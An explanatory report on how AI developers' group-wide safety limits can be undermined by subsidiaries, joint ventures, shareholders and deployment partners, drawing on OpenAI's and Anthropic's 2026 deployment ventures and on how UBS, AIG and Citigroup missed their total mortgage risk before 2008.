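# Group-wide safety limits at AI developers and the risk added by subsidiaries, investments and partners

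## AI developers as groups of companies

A group-wide safety limit caps the total amount of one risk that a company and the organizations connected with it may create. Banks set such limits on losses from lending and trading. For an AI developer, a company that trains its own AI models, the risk might be that a model helps someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Even if a developer keeps that risk low in its own laboratory, the total can grow because other companies sell, install and adapt its models and build products on them. The developer may own some of those companies outright, own part of others, and have only a contract with the rest.

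Developers already publish rules for their own models, called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Once tests show that a model has reached a given level, the developer commits to having the matching safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it trains it further. These rules apply to one model at a time. A limit on a group's total risk requires more, because somebody has to decide which companies count, add up the risk each one contributes, and have the power to stop them.

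Deciding which companies count as part of an AI developer's group became harder in 2026. In May, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced a week apart that each had set up a separate company to install its models in other businesses. The money came from banks and from private-equity firms, which use investors' money to buy companies, run them for some years and sell them. In November, Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. Amazon and Google, which both sell competing models, together held 28% of the company.

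### Kinds of affiliated unit

A parent is a company that controls another company, called its subsidiary. Control here means the power to direct a company's decisions through votes, board seats or contract, not the ability of engineers to correct or shut down an AI system. A group is a parent and every company it controls. OpenAI is the parent of OpenAI Deployment Company, the installation business it launched in May.

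A joint venture is a company that two or more others own. The term does not specify whether any one owner controls it. One example is Anthropic's installation business, which now trades as Ode with Anthropic. Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, calls it a joint venture that Anthropic established with Wall Street firms such as Blackstone.

A minority stake is less than half of a company's shares. Some minority holders have a board seat or a veto, while others, such as Amazon at Anthropic, have no say at all. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic at the November listing, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and none of those shares carries a vote.

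An investment arm is the part of a company that buys stakes in other businesses, for itself or for clients. Goldman Sachs has one in its asset and wealth management business. Marc Nachmann, who runs that business, welcomed the new services company in the press release that Anthropic issued with its partners, both as an investment for the bank's clients and as a source of engineers for companies in its portfolio. An AI developer with its own venture fund is in a similar position with the start-ups it backs. It has money in them, they may well build on its models, and it may have little say in how they do so.

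A deployment partner is an outside company that sells, hosts, adapts or installs a developer's models. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among the consulting firms that bring Claude into the largest enterprises. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are a different kind of deployment partner, since they sell Claude through their cloud services.

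Lawyers generally reserve "affiliate" for companies linked by a chain of control, meaning a parent and its subsidiary or two companies under the same owner, though statutes differ on the details. Many of the bodies above are not affiliates in this sense, but any of them can add to the risk that a developer is trying to limit. The broader term "affiliated unit" covers all of them, as well as outside testers, which examine a model on the developer's behalf.

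The categories overlap, and a company can move from one to another while its work stays much the same. Tomoro is a London consultancy, founded in 2023, that OpenAI agreed to buy for its Deployment Company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* (2026), Tomoro had effectively been OpenAI's unofficial deployment arm in Britain and Europe. The purchase turns it from a deployment partner into a subsidiary of a subsidiary. A limit that covered only subsidiaries would exclude Tomoro's installations before the deal closed and include them afterwards, though the same engineers would be doing similar work for similar customers.

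### OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI (2026) announced the Deployment Company on May 11 and said that it holds a majority stake in the new company and controls it. Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that fit software into a customer's existing systems) joined as partners, led by the private-equity firm TPG. Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield are co-lead founding partners, and the other founding partners include Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and the Spanish bank BBVA. The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested. OpenAI said the initial investment of more than $4 billion would go toward expanding the business and buying other firms.

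The Deployment Company sends engineers to work inside a customer's organisation. They first look for the places where AI could be most useful, choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, and then design, build, test and deploy systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. The connections these engineers make matter most when adding up risk, because a model with access to a hospital's records or a bank's payment software carries a different level of risk from the same model when it can only answer questions. The operation could become large. Tomoro brings about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, the investment and consulting partners together sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and The Next Web cites unnamed industry analysts who expect the unit to employ 2,000 to 4,000 deployment engineers within three years.

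The financial terms come from the press. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) relays a Yahoo Finance story, which cites Reuters, that OpenAI has guaranteed the private-equity backers a return of 17.5% a year for five years. OpenAI did not mention a guarantee in its announcement. The same article puts OpenAI's own commitment at up to $1.5 billion, with $500 million at the start and an option to add $1 billion later, against roughly $4 billion from the investors over the five years. On these figures, OpenAI would supply about 11% of the cash at first and 27% at most. It keeps control through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. A test based on voting control would therefore place the Deployment Company inside OpenAI's group, while one based only on funding would treat it as the investors' company.

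Under the guarantee, OpenAI has to cover the gap if the venture earns less than the promised return, so its obligation grows when the venture does badly. If the investors paid in the whole $4 billion on the first day, a return of 17.5% a year would come to $700 million annually, or $3.5 billion over five years without compounding and close to $5 billion with it. The real figure would be lower if the money arrives in stages. The terms could also affect safety decisions. Halting a model at every customer would cut the income that pays the investors, which would give OpenAI a financial reason to hesitate. This inference does not appear in The Next Web's coverage, where the doubts concern securities regulation, execution and lost profit.

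### Anthropic's services company

Anthropic had announced its own venture a week earlier, on May 4, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as founding partners. General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo Global Management, Sequoia Capital and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also invested. The venture is meant for mid-sized customers, including community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the committed capital as about $1.5 billion, a figure the Wall Street Journal got from people familiar with the matter.

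In July the company took the name Ode with Anthropic. It had already absorbed Fractional AI, an applied-AI consultancy acquired in May, whose two co-founders became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer. In August Ode bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, for an undisclosed price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). An affiliated unit was therefore making acquisitions when it was only a few months old, and if Anthropic had listed its units in May, the list would have been out of date by the end of the summer.

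How far Anthropic controls Ode is harder to establish than how far OpenAI controls its Deployment Company. The launch release from Ode with Anthropic (2026) calls Ode a "standalone company", and the partners had used nearly the same phrase in May. This label is weak evidence of independence, because OpenAI also calls its Deployment Company a "standalone business unit" in the same announcement in which it asserts majority ownership and control and promises that the unit will operate as an extension of OpenAI. Anthropic's May announcement gave no ownership percentages and did not mention board seats. The Next Web reports that the three principal investors put in $300 million each, which would be a fifth of the capital apiece, but their voting power may not match their investment, since companies can issue super-voting shares, as the Deployment Company did.

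Anthropic's engineers work inside Ode's team, and Ode is meant to keep its implementations up to date with changes in Claude by coordinating closely with Anthropic's research and product staff. Ode also belongs to the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's programme for consultancies and integrators, so it is both a joint venture and a deployment partner. Anthropic can therefore influence what Ode builds through its staff and its supply of the model, regardless of its shareholding. Whether it could order Ode to stop an installation depends on voting rights and contracts, not on the presence of its engineers.

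### Cross-shareholdings

In the cases so far, the developer has been the parent company, but it can also be a company in which others hold stakes. The documents from Anthropic's stock-market listing describe its position as such a company in detail. Anthropic filed its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it on November 2.

Anthropic separates economic rights from votes even more sharply than the Deployment Company does. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of share. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders organised, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally but no claim on profits. The Long-Term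 Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic and Google's 13.4% stake are entirely Class N stock. At the offer price of $83 a share, Lichtenberg values them at about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also owns notes that it could exchange for more shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, although a cap on its stake restricts when it can convert. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google in a private purchase of $26 billion of stock at the same price. Neither Amazon nor Google is a parent of Anthropic by the test of corporate control, but serious harm at Anthropic would affect their balance sheets. From January to September 2026, the value of Amazon's private holdings on its books rose by $62.9 billion, mostly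 because of Anthropic.

The same companies sell Anthropic's models. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives 47% for 2025, through Amazon and Google, and calculates that the platforms kept some 16 cents of each dollar. Amazon and Google also supply computing power, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much it uses. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the company's total contractual obligations in the November amendment at $895.4 billion. Anthropic warned investors that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting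 conflicts are hard to foresee or reduce.

Which company should count the other under a risk limit depends on the direction of the relationship. Anthropic is a funded company of Amazon, which has a large sum at stake in it but cannot vote on its safety decisions. Amazon is also a deployment partner of Anthropic, because it supplies Anthropic's models to customers that Anthropic did not sign up itself. Each is therefore an affiliated unit of the other, though neither controls the other. The computing contracts add a further complication, because a pause in sales through one of these partners would not change the bill for that partner's computers.

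Investors also connect the rival developers. Goldman Sachs is a founding partner of both OpenAI Deployment Company and Ode. Groups defined strictly by control seldom overlap, but networks of affiliated units do.

### How a parent's limit fails

Banks, insurers and industrial groups have already faced the problem of a shared risk spread over many units. The facts above about ownership, money and sales show that similar conditions exist at AI developers, but they do not show that a limit has failed. A parent's limit can fail in four ways.

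- A unit lies outside the limit. The developer writes its ceiling for its own laboratory and its subsidiaries, and a joint venture or a reseller adds to the same risk without anyone counting it.
- Each unit meets its own limit and the total is still too high. Ten installers might each take on a tolerable number of risky customers and together exceed anything the parent would have accepted, much as separate businesses within UBS, the Swiss bank, built up American mortgage risk before the 2008 financial crisis.
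- One unit cuts a risk while another adds it. A laboratory could withhold a model's hacking abilities from the public while an affiliated company offers the same abilities to its customers on looser terms.
- The parent bears the harm of a unit it did not govern. It may have guaranteed the unit's debts, lent it a name, or simply own too much of it to walk away.

Owning an affiliate is not evidence of a safety failure, and the announcements and press reports on the two installation companies describe no safety breach at either. Ownership can make a limit easier to enforce, because OpenAI can give orders to a subsidiary but would have to negotiate with an outside partner. Once Tomoro belongs to the group, its engineers will answer to a company that OpenAI controls.

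## How UBS, AIG and Citigroup missed their total mortgage risk

Before the financial crisis of 2008, the Swiss bank UBS, the American insurer AIG and the American bank Citigroup each took on the risk of American home loans in several units at once. Each lost more than $20 billion. Public investigators later examined all three and documented in detail how each company's total risk grew and who knew about it. An AI developer's risk is not measured in dollars, so the lessons that carry over are about how reports, approvals and limits broke down.

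### Mortgages, CDOs and super-senior tranches

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold securities that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. These mortgage-backed securities came in layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first and the bottom one absorbed the first losses, so rating agencies gave the top tranche their best grade, AAA, and the lower ones weaker grades such as BBB.

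The lower tranches were hard to sell, so bankers created a buyer for them, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO bought lower-rated tranches from many mortgage securities, pooled them and issued new tranches. Most of the new tranches received an AAA rating, although the pool consisted largely of lower-rated ones. Mortgages in different regions eventually failed together, but securities firms had argued, and rating agencies had agreed, that those in one region would hold up if those in another failed. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, likens the pool to a loaf of sliced bread, in which one mouldy slice usually means there are others.

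The super-senior tranche was the safest layer of a CDO, ranking above even the ordinary AAA tranches. It paid so little interest that outside investors rarely wanted it, and the banks that built CDOs often kept it.

A company could also take on mortgage risk without owning mortgages or mortgage securities. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and promises to cover any loss on a security that someone else holds. Lending to homeowners, holding a mortgage security, keeping a super-senior tranche and selling a swap often happen in different departments, but all four lose money when enough homeowners stop paying.

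### Three units at UBS

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation. A write-down is a cut in the recorded value of something a company owns.

From 2004 until August 2007, UBS's directors and top executives kept to a conservative risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk a board has said it will accept. They repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits and turned down deals in leveraged finance, which is lending to companies already heavily in debt. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS preferred securities it could sell quickly to loans it would have to keep, and American mortgage securities seemed to fit that preference. But the board also wanted the investment bank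 to become a market leader and set it very ambitious profit targets. Some people the regulator interviewed thought these aims conflicted, while others thought the existing limits left enough room for both.

UBS created Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund inside the group, so that wealthy clients could invest in riskier strategies. It opened in June 2006 with many managers from the investment bank's bond business. Its holdings included net interest margin securities, which are claims on the interest left over after a mortgage security has paid its other investors. These carried more risk than super-senior tranches. UBS closed the fund in May 2007.

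The second unit was the CDO desk in the investment bank. Its traders bought mortgage securities, held them in a "warehouse" until they had enough for a CDO, sold the lower tranches to investors and kept the super-senior one. By the start of the crisis, the desk held super-senior tranches with a face value of about $50 billion. The traders were convinced they could sell them at short notice.

A third unit, the desk that managed the group's spare cash, held about $30 billion in asset-backed securities in June 2007. These resemble mortgage-backed securities but can also be backed by other kinds of loan. The desk's holdings included car loans, student loans, credit-card debt and equipment leases, so only part of the $30 billion was exposed to the housing market. A bank should keep cash it may need at short notice in assets it can sell quickly, and the desk's staff assumed that they could sell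 these securities within a month at an acceptable price. The desk was also supposed to make a profit, which gave it a reason to seek higher returns than the safest assets pay.

Super-senior tranches accounted for $21.7 billion of the write-downs, more than any other source. Dillon Read and the cash desk together lost another $21.09 billion on AAA-rated securities. The regulator attributes about 22% of the total write-downs, or roughly $9.4 billion, to Dillon Read, which would leave almost $12 billion for the cash desk. But the same summary lists only $1.99 billion in write-downs on the liquidity reserve and does not explain the difference. The cash desk's share is therefore much less certain than those of Dillon Read and the CDO desk.

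### Why UBS's managers did not know the total

UBS reported its net exposure to senior managers, which is the risk that remains after subtracting hedges, contracts that pay out when a holding loses value. It left holdings that traders regarded as fully hedged out of the reports. Some of these hedges, which UBS called AMPS trades, covered only the first 2% to 4% of the loss.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of a security and has a hedge that covers losses of up to 3% of its value. If the security loses 1%, or $10 million, the hedge pays for all of it. If it loses 40%, or $400 million, the hedge pays $30 million and the bank loses the other $370 million. A net report that treats the position as hedged shows zero in both cases. Even if UBS had put a hedge of this kind on all $50 billion of its super-senior tranches, it would have covered at most $2 billion, against write-downs of $21.7 billion.

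Other hedges depended on monoline insurers, specialist companies that guarantee bonds. A fall in the value of CDOs also weakened the insurers that had guaranteed them, so this protection was least reliable when UBS most needed it. UBS judged these insurers mainly on its own internal ratings and did not account for this link.

UBS's main risk measure, value at risk (VaR), also hid the mortgage risk. VaR uses past price movements to estimate how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. UBS's risk measures relied so heavily on the AAA ratings of super-senior tranches that the tranches counted as neutral and did not appear in key internal reports. Executives also relied on stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, but the bank had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press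 summary of the bank's account to its shareholders, VaR and the stress tests were based on data from five years of fairly steady growth.

Senior managers at UBS had no concise overview of subprime positions across the bank. Adding up each unit's figures would not have helped, because the units had already netted them down to almost nothing and the total would have looked reassuringly small. In August 2007, UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions in the American mortgage market that would gain from rising prices and 66.1 billion that would gain from falling prices. Even the difference between the two was more than 100 billion francs.

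A ceiling on face value would have applied regardless of ratings or hedges, but UBS had none for most business lines. Its approval procedures were unlikely to produce one, because managers approved CDOs one deal at a time and late in the process. For AMPS hedges, the approval process began only after the desk had acquired or kept the tranches, so a refusal would have left the bank with the same tranches and no hedge. Reviewing the trades as a new line of business would have forced managers to ask how large the whole activity should become. UBS was preparing such a review in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market fell. The regulator thought an earlier review might have led to a ceiling, which might have limited the exposure.

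Cheap money from the parent encouraged the growth. Until the summer of 2007, UBS funded all its businesses on the same terms, whatever they did with the money. The group could borrow cheaply because of its AA+ credit rating, and the CDO desk used that money to hold super-senior tranches. These paid only slightly more than the funding cost, so the desk needed a very large volume to earn an attractive profit. Senior managers had discussed limits on the size of the balance sheet since 2005, but a group risk committee turned down a request for hard limits as late as March 2007.

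Dillon Read's losses gave UBS a chance to discover similar risks elsewhere. When the risk committee discussed the losses, the internal auditors pointed out that a AAA-rated CDO tranche can lose its protection much more suddenly than a AAA-rated corporate bond, because losses can quickly wipe out the tranches beneath it. The committee asked for a review, known as the "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank held similar positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had broken out. In the meantime, the CDO desk kept adding super-senior tranches. UBS closed Dillon Read in May 2007, but in a paper from the end of that month, managers of the bond business still forecast growth that would require much higher VaR limits.

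The bank's own analysts had been publishing pessimistic research on subprime loans since the start of that year. But they did not predict losses on AAA-rated securities, so their research could have prompted closer questions about the CDO desk but would not have answered them.

### Limits of the UBS evidence

Dillon Read, the part of UBS most like an AI developer's affiliate, caused a minority of the write-downs. The investment bank, which included the CDO desk and the cash desk, accounted for the other 78% or so. A policy focused on outlying units, with little scrutiny of the main business, would have missed most of the loss. Dillon Read also harmed the group indirectly. Setting it up took experienced people away from the investment bank, and winding it up occupied senior managers in the months when they could still have reduced the mortgage positions.

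The Swiss regulator did not describe any unit breaking a limit. Of the ways a parent's limit can fail, UBS comes closest to the one where each unit stays within its own limit but the total is still too large. No single factor explains the loss, and not every weakness amounted to bad management on its own. The regulator found no evidence that managers had deliberately harmed the bank or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. Nearly all other market participants and the supervisory authorities themselves had also misjudged the same securities.

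The regulator judged that even having no balance-sheet limits was a legitimate business decision. But it found that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, because the bank had neither correctly assessed nor adequately limited the risk of the securities it kept. These findings suggest that a group may choose which kind of limit to use, provided that at least one of its controls actually restrains the risk. A single group-wide limit might still not have saved UBS, because one based on value at risk (VaR) would hardly have counted the super-senior tranches.

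### AIG

At AIG, one subsidiary sold protection against losses on mortgage securities while another business invested in them. The subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold the protection as credit default swaps, which its parent guaranteed. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) puts the subsidiary's whole derivatives portfolio at $2.7 trillion, but that is the total face value of the contracts, far more than AIG could plausibly have lost. The swaps were not legally insurance, so no rule required the subsidiary to set aside a reserve for claims. But it had agreed to hand over cash or other collateral if the protected securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG.

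Some executives at the subsidiary recognised the danger. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* describes how Gene Park, one of its managers, asked a colleague to check how much of the insured CDOs consisted of high-risk mortgages, and learned that the share was far larger than a consultant had told him. In February 2006, Park and others persuaded the subsidiary's head, Joseph Cassano, to stop writing swaps on subprime mortgage securities. In July, staff were still completing deals that had been under way when the decision was made. The decision also left in place the swaps that AIG had already sold. At its peak, AIG's hedging of its subprime exposure amounted to millions of dollars, while the swaps amounted to many billions.

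AIG's other large mortgage position grew out of securities lending. AIG lent some of its life insurers' bonds to other financial firms in return for cash, which it had to repay when the borrower returned the bond. Suppose AIG lent a bond for $100 and spent the $100 on a mortgage security. If the borrower returned the bond when AIG could sell the mortgage security for only $80, AIG had to find the other $20 elsewhere. By the end of 2007, AIG had lent out $75 billion of securities. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) estimates that the programme ultimately lost at least $21 billion.

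The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's evidence does not establish that the lending business bought mortgage securities just as Financial Products was backing away from them, although these two accounts together suggest it. *September 2008*, the Commission's chapter on AIG's rescue, gives a total for the mortgage investments in mid-2008 but no purchase dates. The lending business may have bought some before Financial Products stopped and some afterwards. The evidence does establish that the decision at Financial Products did not protect the group from mortgage losses, because AIG still had the old swaps and a large mortgage portfolio elsewhere.

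The two businesses then drained cash from the group at the same time. Buyers of the swaps demanded collateral as mortgage securities fell, and firms that had borrowed AIG's bonds wanted their cash back. By late August 2008 the parent had to put money into the lending subsidiary. Eric Dinallo, New York's former insurance superintendent, testified that disputes over the swaps made it harder to wind down the lending programme in an orderly way and caused its customers to demand their money sooner. Separate loss estimates for the two businesses would not capture how trouble in one made the other's position worse.

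AIG owned more than $1 trillion of assets but could not freely use them to meet these demands. Most of its cash was in insurance subsidiaries, whose regulators restricted transfers to the parent and to troubled businesses such as Financial Products. In the second week of September, AIG's treasurer told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the parent and Financial Products were days away from running out of cash.

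Supervision was divided in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* explains that the federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the holding company and had primary responsibility for Financial Products, while various states regulated most of the American operating subsidiaries. John Reich, the thrift office's former director, told the Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's swap liability was. A week before Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral, a limited review by his office had concluded that the risk was too small to measure.

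The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that popular accounts blame AIG's collapse almost entirely on Financial Products and that securities lending was just as important. The design of the rescue also suggests that both mattered. Besides lending to the group, the New York Fed created a separate vehicle to buy mortgage securities from AIG's life insurers, according to GAO (2009), the audit office of the US Congress. The evidence on what headquarters knew about the combined exposure is thinner for AIG than for UBS, so AIG's case shows more clearly how two units can add to the same loss than why a parent fails to notice.

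### Citigroup

Citigroup did limit one form of its CDO risk, which came from promises called liquidity puts. To fund some CDOs cheaply, its CDO desk sold their top tranches as commercial paper, short-term debt that the CDO had to replace with new debt every few days or weeks. Investors accepted this because Citibank, the group's main banking subsidiary, promised to buy the paper if nobody else would. Citibank earned a fee for this promise, and the traders believed it would never have to buy the paper. A committee that reviewed new products examined the quality of the underlying assets and approved the puts as low-risk, but it did not consider what would happen if buyers withdrew across the whole market.

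Citibank's treasury department capped the total of these puts, allowed one final exception and then enforced the cap. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the desk still needed somewhere to put super-senior tranches to keep producing CDOs. It therefore accumulated billions of dollars' worth, mostly before August 2007, that it could have sold only at a loss. Holding these tranches added the same mortgage risk that the cap on puts had limited.

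There was also a broader limit on top-rated asset-backed securities, which included the puts. Part of the problem was weak enforcement, as risk managers granted exceptions and raised limits even though they had told regulators they would keep the businesses in check. In a letter to Citibank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2008), which supervised the bank, concluded that independent risk managers had played no discernible part in restraining risk in any of the major problem areas, and that Citigroup had allowed CDOs "to expand unrestrained".

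Citigroup also overestimated how well its hedges protected it. It often bought protection on its super-senior tranches from monoline insurers and then assumed that it had neutralised the risk. Prices of super-senior tranches of synthetic CDOs, which are CDOs built from credit default swaps, had barely moved, so Citigroup's capital models led it to judge that it needed almost no capital against those it held for trading.

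Citigroup's exposure was harder to add up than UBS's because several of its divisions could hold opposite sides of the same CDO. The CDO desk might build it, a second division might buy protection from it on the mortgage securities inside it, and a third might promise to cover its payments if it ran out of money. When the mortgages failed, the CDO would have to pay the second division and might then have to collect from the third. Adding all three positions together would overstate Citigroup's loss, because some of the money would only move between divisions. Looking at any one division would be just as misleading. Citigroup had also not aligned its businesses with its legal entities, so a complicated deal could involve several of its companies and more than one regulator.

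Barnes (2010), who had worked in Citigroup's market-risk department, testified that it ran stress tests for divisions, desks and individual market factors. Each business, including the CDO desk, was responsible for valuing its own positions, and a separate finance group checked the values. Such stress tests can work well for one desk and still miss what happens when several desks depend on the same mortgages. In November 2007, after heavy losses appeared, regulators noted that the nature, origin and size of the CDO exposure had surprised many senior managers and directors.

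Citigroup's public figures lagged even further behind. On October 15, 2007, it reported $13 billion of subprime exposure, about a quarter of the $55 billion figure that its board and its audit and risk committee received. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) asked the company to explain the discrepancy, and cited an internal breakdown of $13 billion in subprime exposure, $16 billion in super-senior debt and $27 billion in liquidity and similar puts, which adds up to $56 billion, presumably because of rounding. When Citigroup disclosed the $55 billion in November, it warned of write-downs of up to $11 billion, according to Flatt's *Citigroup Sets Up Subprime Task Force*.

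Charles Prince, the chief executive, left that month. According to HousingWire, he later told the Commission that hearing about $40 billion in AAA-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention. The position was 2% of the balance sheet, and its rating implied almost no risk. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee, said directors had to rely on staff to tell them what the trading books contained, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Both accounts are self-interested, but they fit what regulators wrote in November 2007, before either man testified.

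Some parts of Citigroup had reason to worry earlier. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007* lists Citigroup among the banks that cut mortgage exposure in some areas around the end of 2006 while increasing it in others. Richard Bowen, who checked the quality of home loans as a mortgage underwriter at the bank, has said he warned its risk team about bad loans as early as 2006, according to City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*. In his evidence to the Commission, *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III*, Bowen (2010) recounts taking his concerns to Rubin and other leaders in November 2007, when the CDO losses were already coming to light.

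The Commission's chapters on the CDO business show one part of the bank adding exposure while others reduced theirs, but they do not establish whether Bowen's findings, or those of the mortgage units generally, reached the CDO desk. The bank would first have needed a reporting line if the desk never received these warnings, or someone with the power to overrule the desk if it ignored them.

Citigroup eventually lost $30 billion on super-senior CDOs, according to HousingWire. City A.M. reports a $50 billion loss on complex debt securities, a looser category that may include other positions. American taxpayers put $45 billion into the company in 2008, according to The Independent's *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*.

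The table sets the three companies side by side.

| | UBS | AIG | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the risk built up** | Dillon Read, the CDO desk and the desk that managed spare cash | Swaps at Financial Products and mortgage investments in securities lending | Liquidity puts at Citibank and super-senior tranches that the CDO desk kept |
| **What hid the total** | Net reporting, weak hedges and trust in AAA ratings | Different kinds of contract under different regulators | Faith in hedges and opposite positions in several divisions |
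| **Control that failed** | No ceiling on face value for most businesses; the "Deep Dive" came too late | The halt on new swaps left existing swaps and the lending business untouched | A cap on puts left room for other CDO exposure; managers granted exceptions to limits |
| **Reported loss** | $42.8 billion in write-downs, about 22% from Dillon Read | At least $21 billion from securities lending alone | $30 billion on super-senior CDOs |
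| **Unresolved question** | How much the cash desk lost | Whether the lending business bought mortgage securities as Financial Products stopped insuring them | Whether the CDO desk knew what the mortgage units had found |

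## Deciding which units the policy covers

A group-wide limit starts with a list of the units it covers. A list that is too short leaves out some of the risk, while one that is too long includes companies the parent cannot give orders to. The developer's own laboratory also belongs on the list, because the main business can add more risk than a smaller unit. At UBS, for example, the investment bank caused far more of the mortgage loss than the hedge fund did.

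A developer can use four tests to decide which other units to include. A majority ownership test covers companies in which the parent holds more than half the shares. A corporate control test covers companies whose decisions the parent can direct. An access test covers any organisation that can use whatever is dangerous, such as the files that make up a model or a version of the model without safeguards. A rescue test covers units that the parent would probably support in a crisis even if it had no duty to.

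### Majority ownership

Ownership is the easiest test to check, because two auditors who read the same share register should reach the same answer. An ownership test would cover OpenAI Deployment Company, in which OpenAI says it holds a majority stake. But a developer can hold different proportions of a company's shares, votes and money, as OpenAI does there, so a policy has to state which of the three it counts.

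A parent can also keep its holdings just below a majority-ownership threshold. It could cut its stake in a unit to 49% and keep the contracts and board seats that let it run the unit. Or three of its subsidiaries could each buy 20% of a venture, so that each is a minority holder although the group owns 60%. To cover the second arrangement, a rule must add up holdings across the group and trace them through chains of companies.

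Anthropic already applies an ownership test to its customers. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where it does not sell, such as China. The bar applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese-owned firm cannot avoid it by buying Claude through a subsidiary in another country. A developer can evidently base a policy on who owns a company, but this one applies only to customers and places no limit on Anthropic's own affiliated units.

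The US Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for export controls the same month. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may not send certain American goods and technology without a licence. Previously, a subsidiary of a listed company generally escaped the restrictions unless the department had listed it too. The new rule extended them to any company in which listed organisations' combined stakes are at least 50%, so stakes of 30% and 20% are enough. A joint venture split exactly in half would meet this threshold but not Anthropic's, which requires more than half. Anthropic's wider bar on control from unsupported regions might still cover it.

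The department suspended the export rule on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless the government extended it. Both rules are evidence that companies can trace ownership. But because they are meant to keep technology away from particular buyers, they are not evidence that an ownership percentage is a good boundary for a safety limit.

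### Corporate control

A control test still covers a unit after the parent's holding falls to 49%, provided the parent can direct the unit's decisions. It would also cover a venture in which the developer owns few shares but holds super-voting stock or appoints most of the directors. But outsiders often cannot apply the test, as with Ode, Anthropic's installation venture.

Some ventures have no single controller. If four investors each hold a quarter of the votes and major decisions need the support of three investors, none can direct the company alone, so it falls outside all four groups. A developer could also keep a unit outside its limit by giving most of the votes to a friendly trust, keeping an option to buy the shares later, and continuing to shape the unit's work as its supplier. A policy could close part of this gap by treating purchase options, and vetoes over budgets or appointments,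 as signs of control.

### Affiliates in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI that defines an affiliate by control. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. The definition gives no percentage and does not explain what counts as control.

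Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a laboratory with $50 million in revenue trains such a model. If a retailer with $10 billion in revenue controls the laboratory, the laboratory counts as large. If the retailer owns 30% of the laboratory but does not control it, the retailer's revenue does not count, and the laboratory has lighter duties. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million during debate on the bill. The higher threshold makes a parent's revenue more likely to determine whether a laboratory with modest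 sales of its own counts as large.

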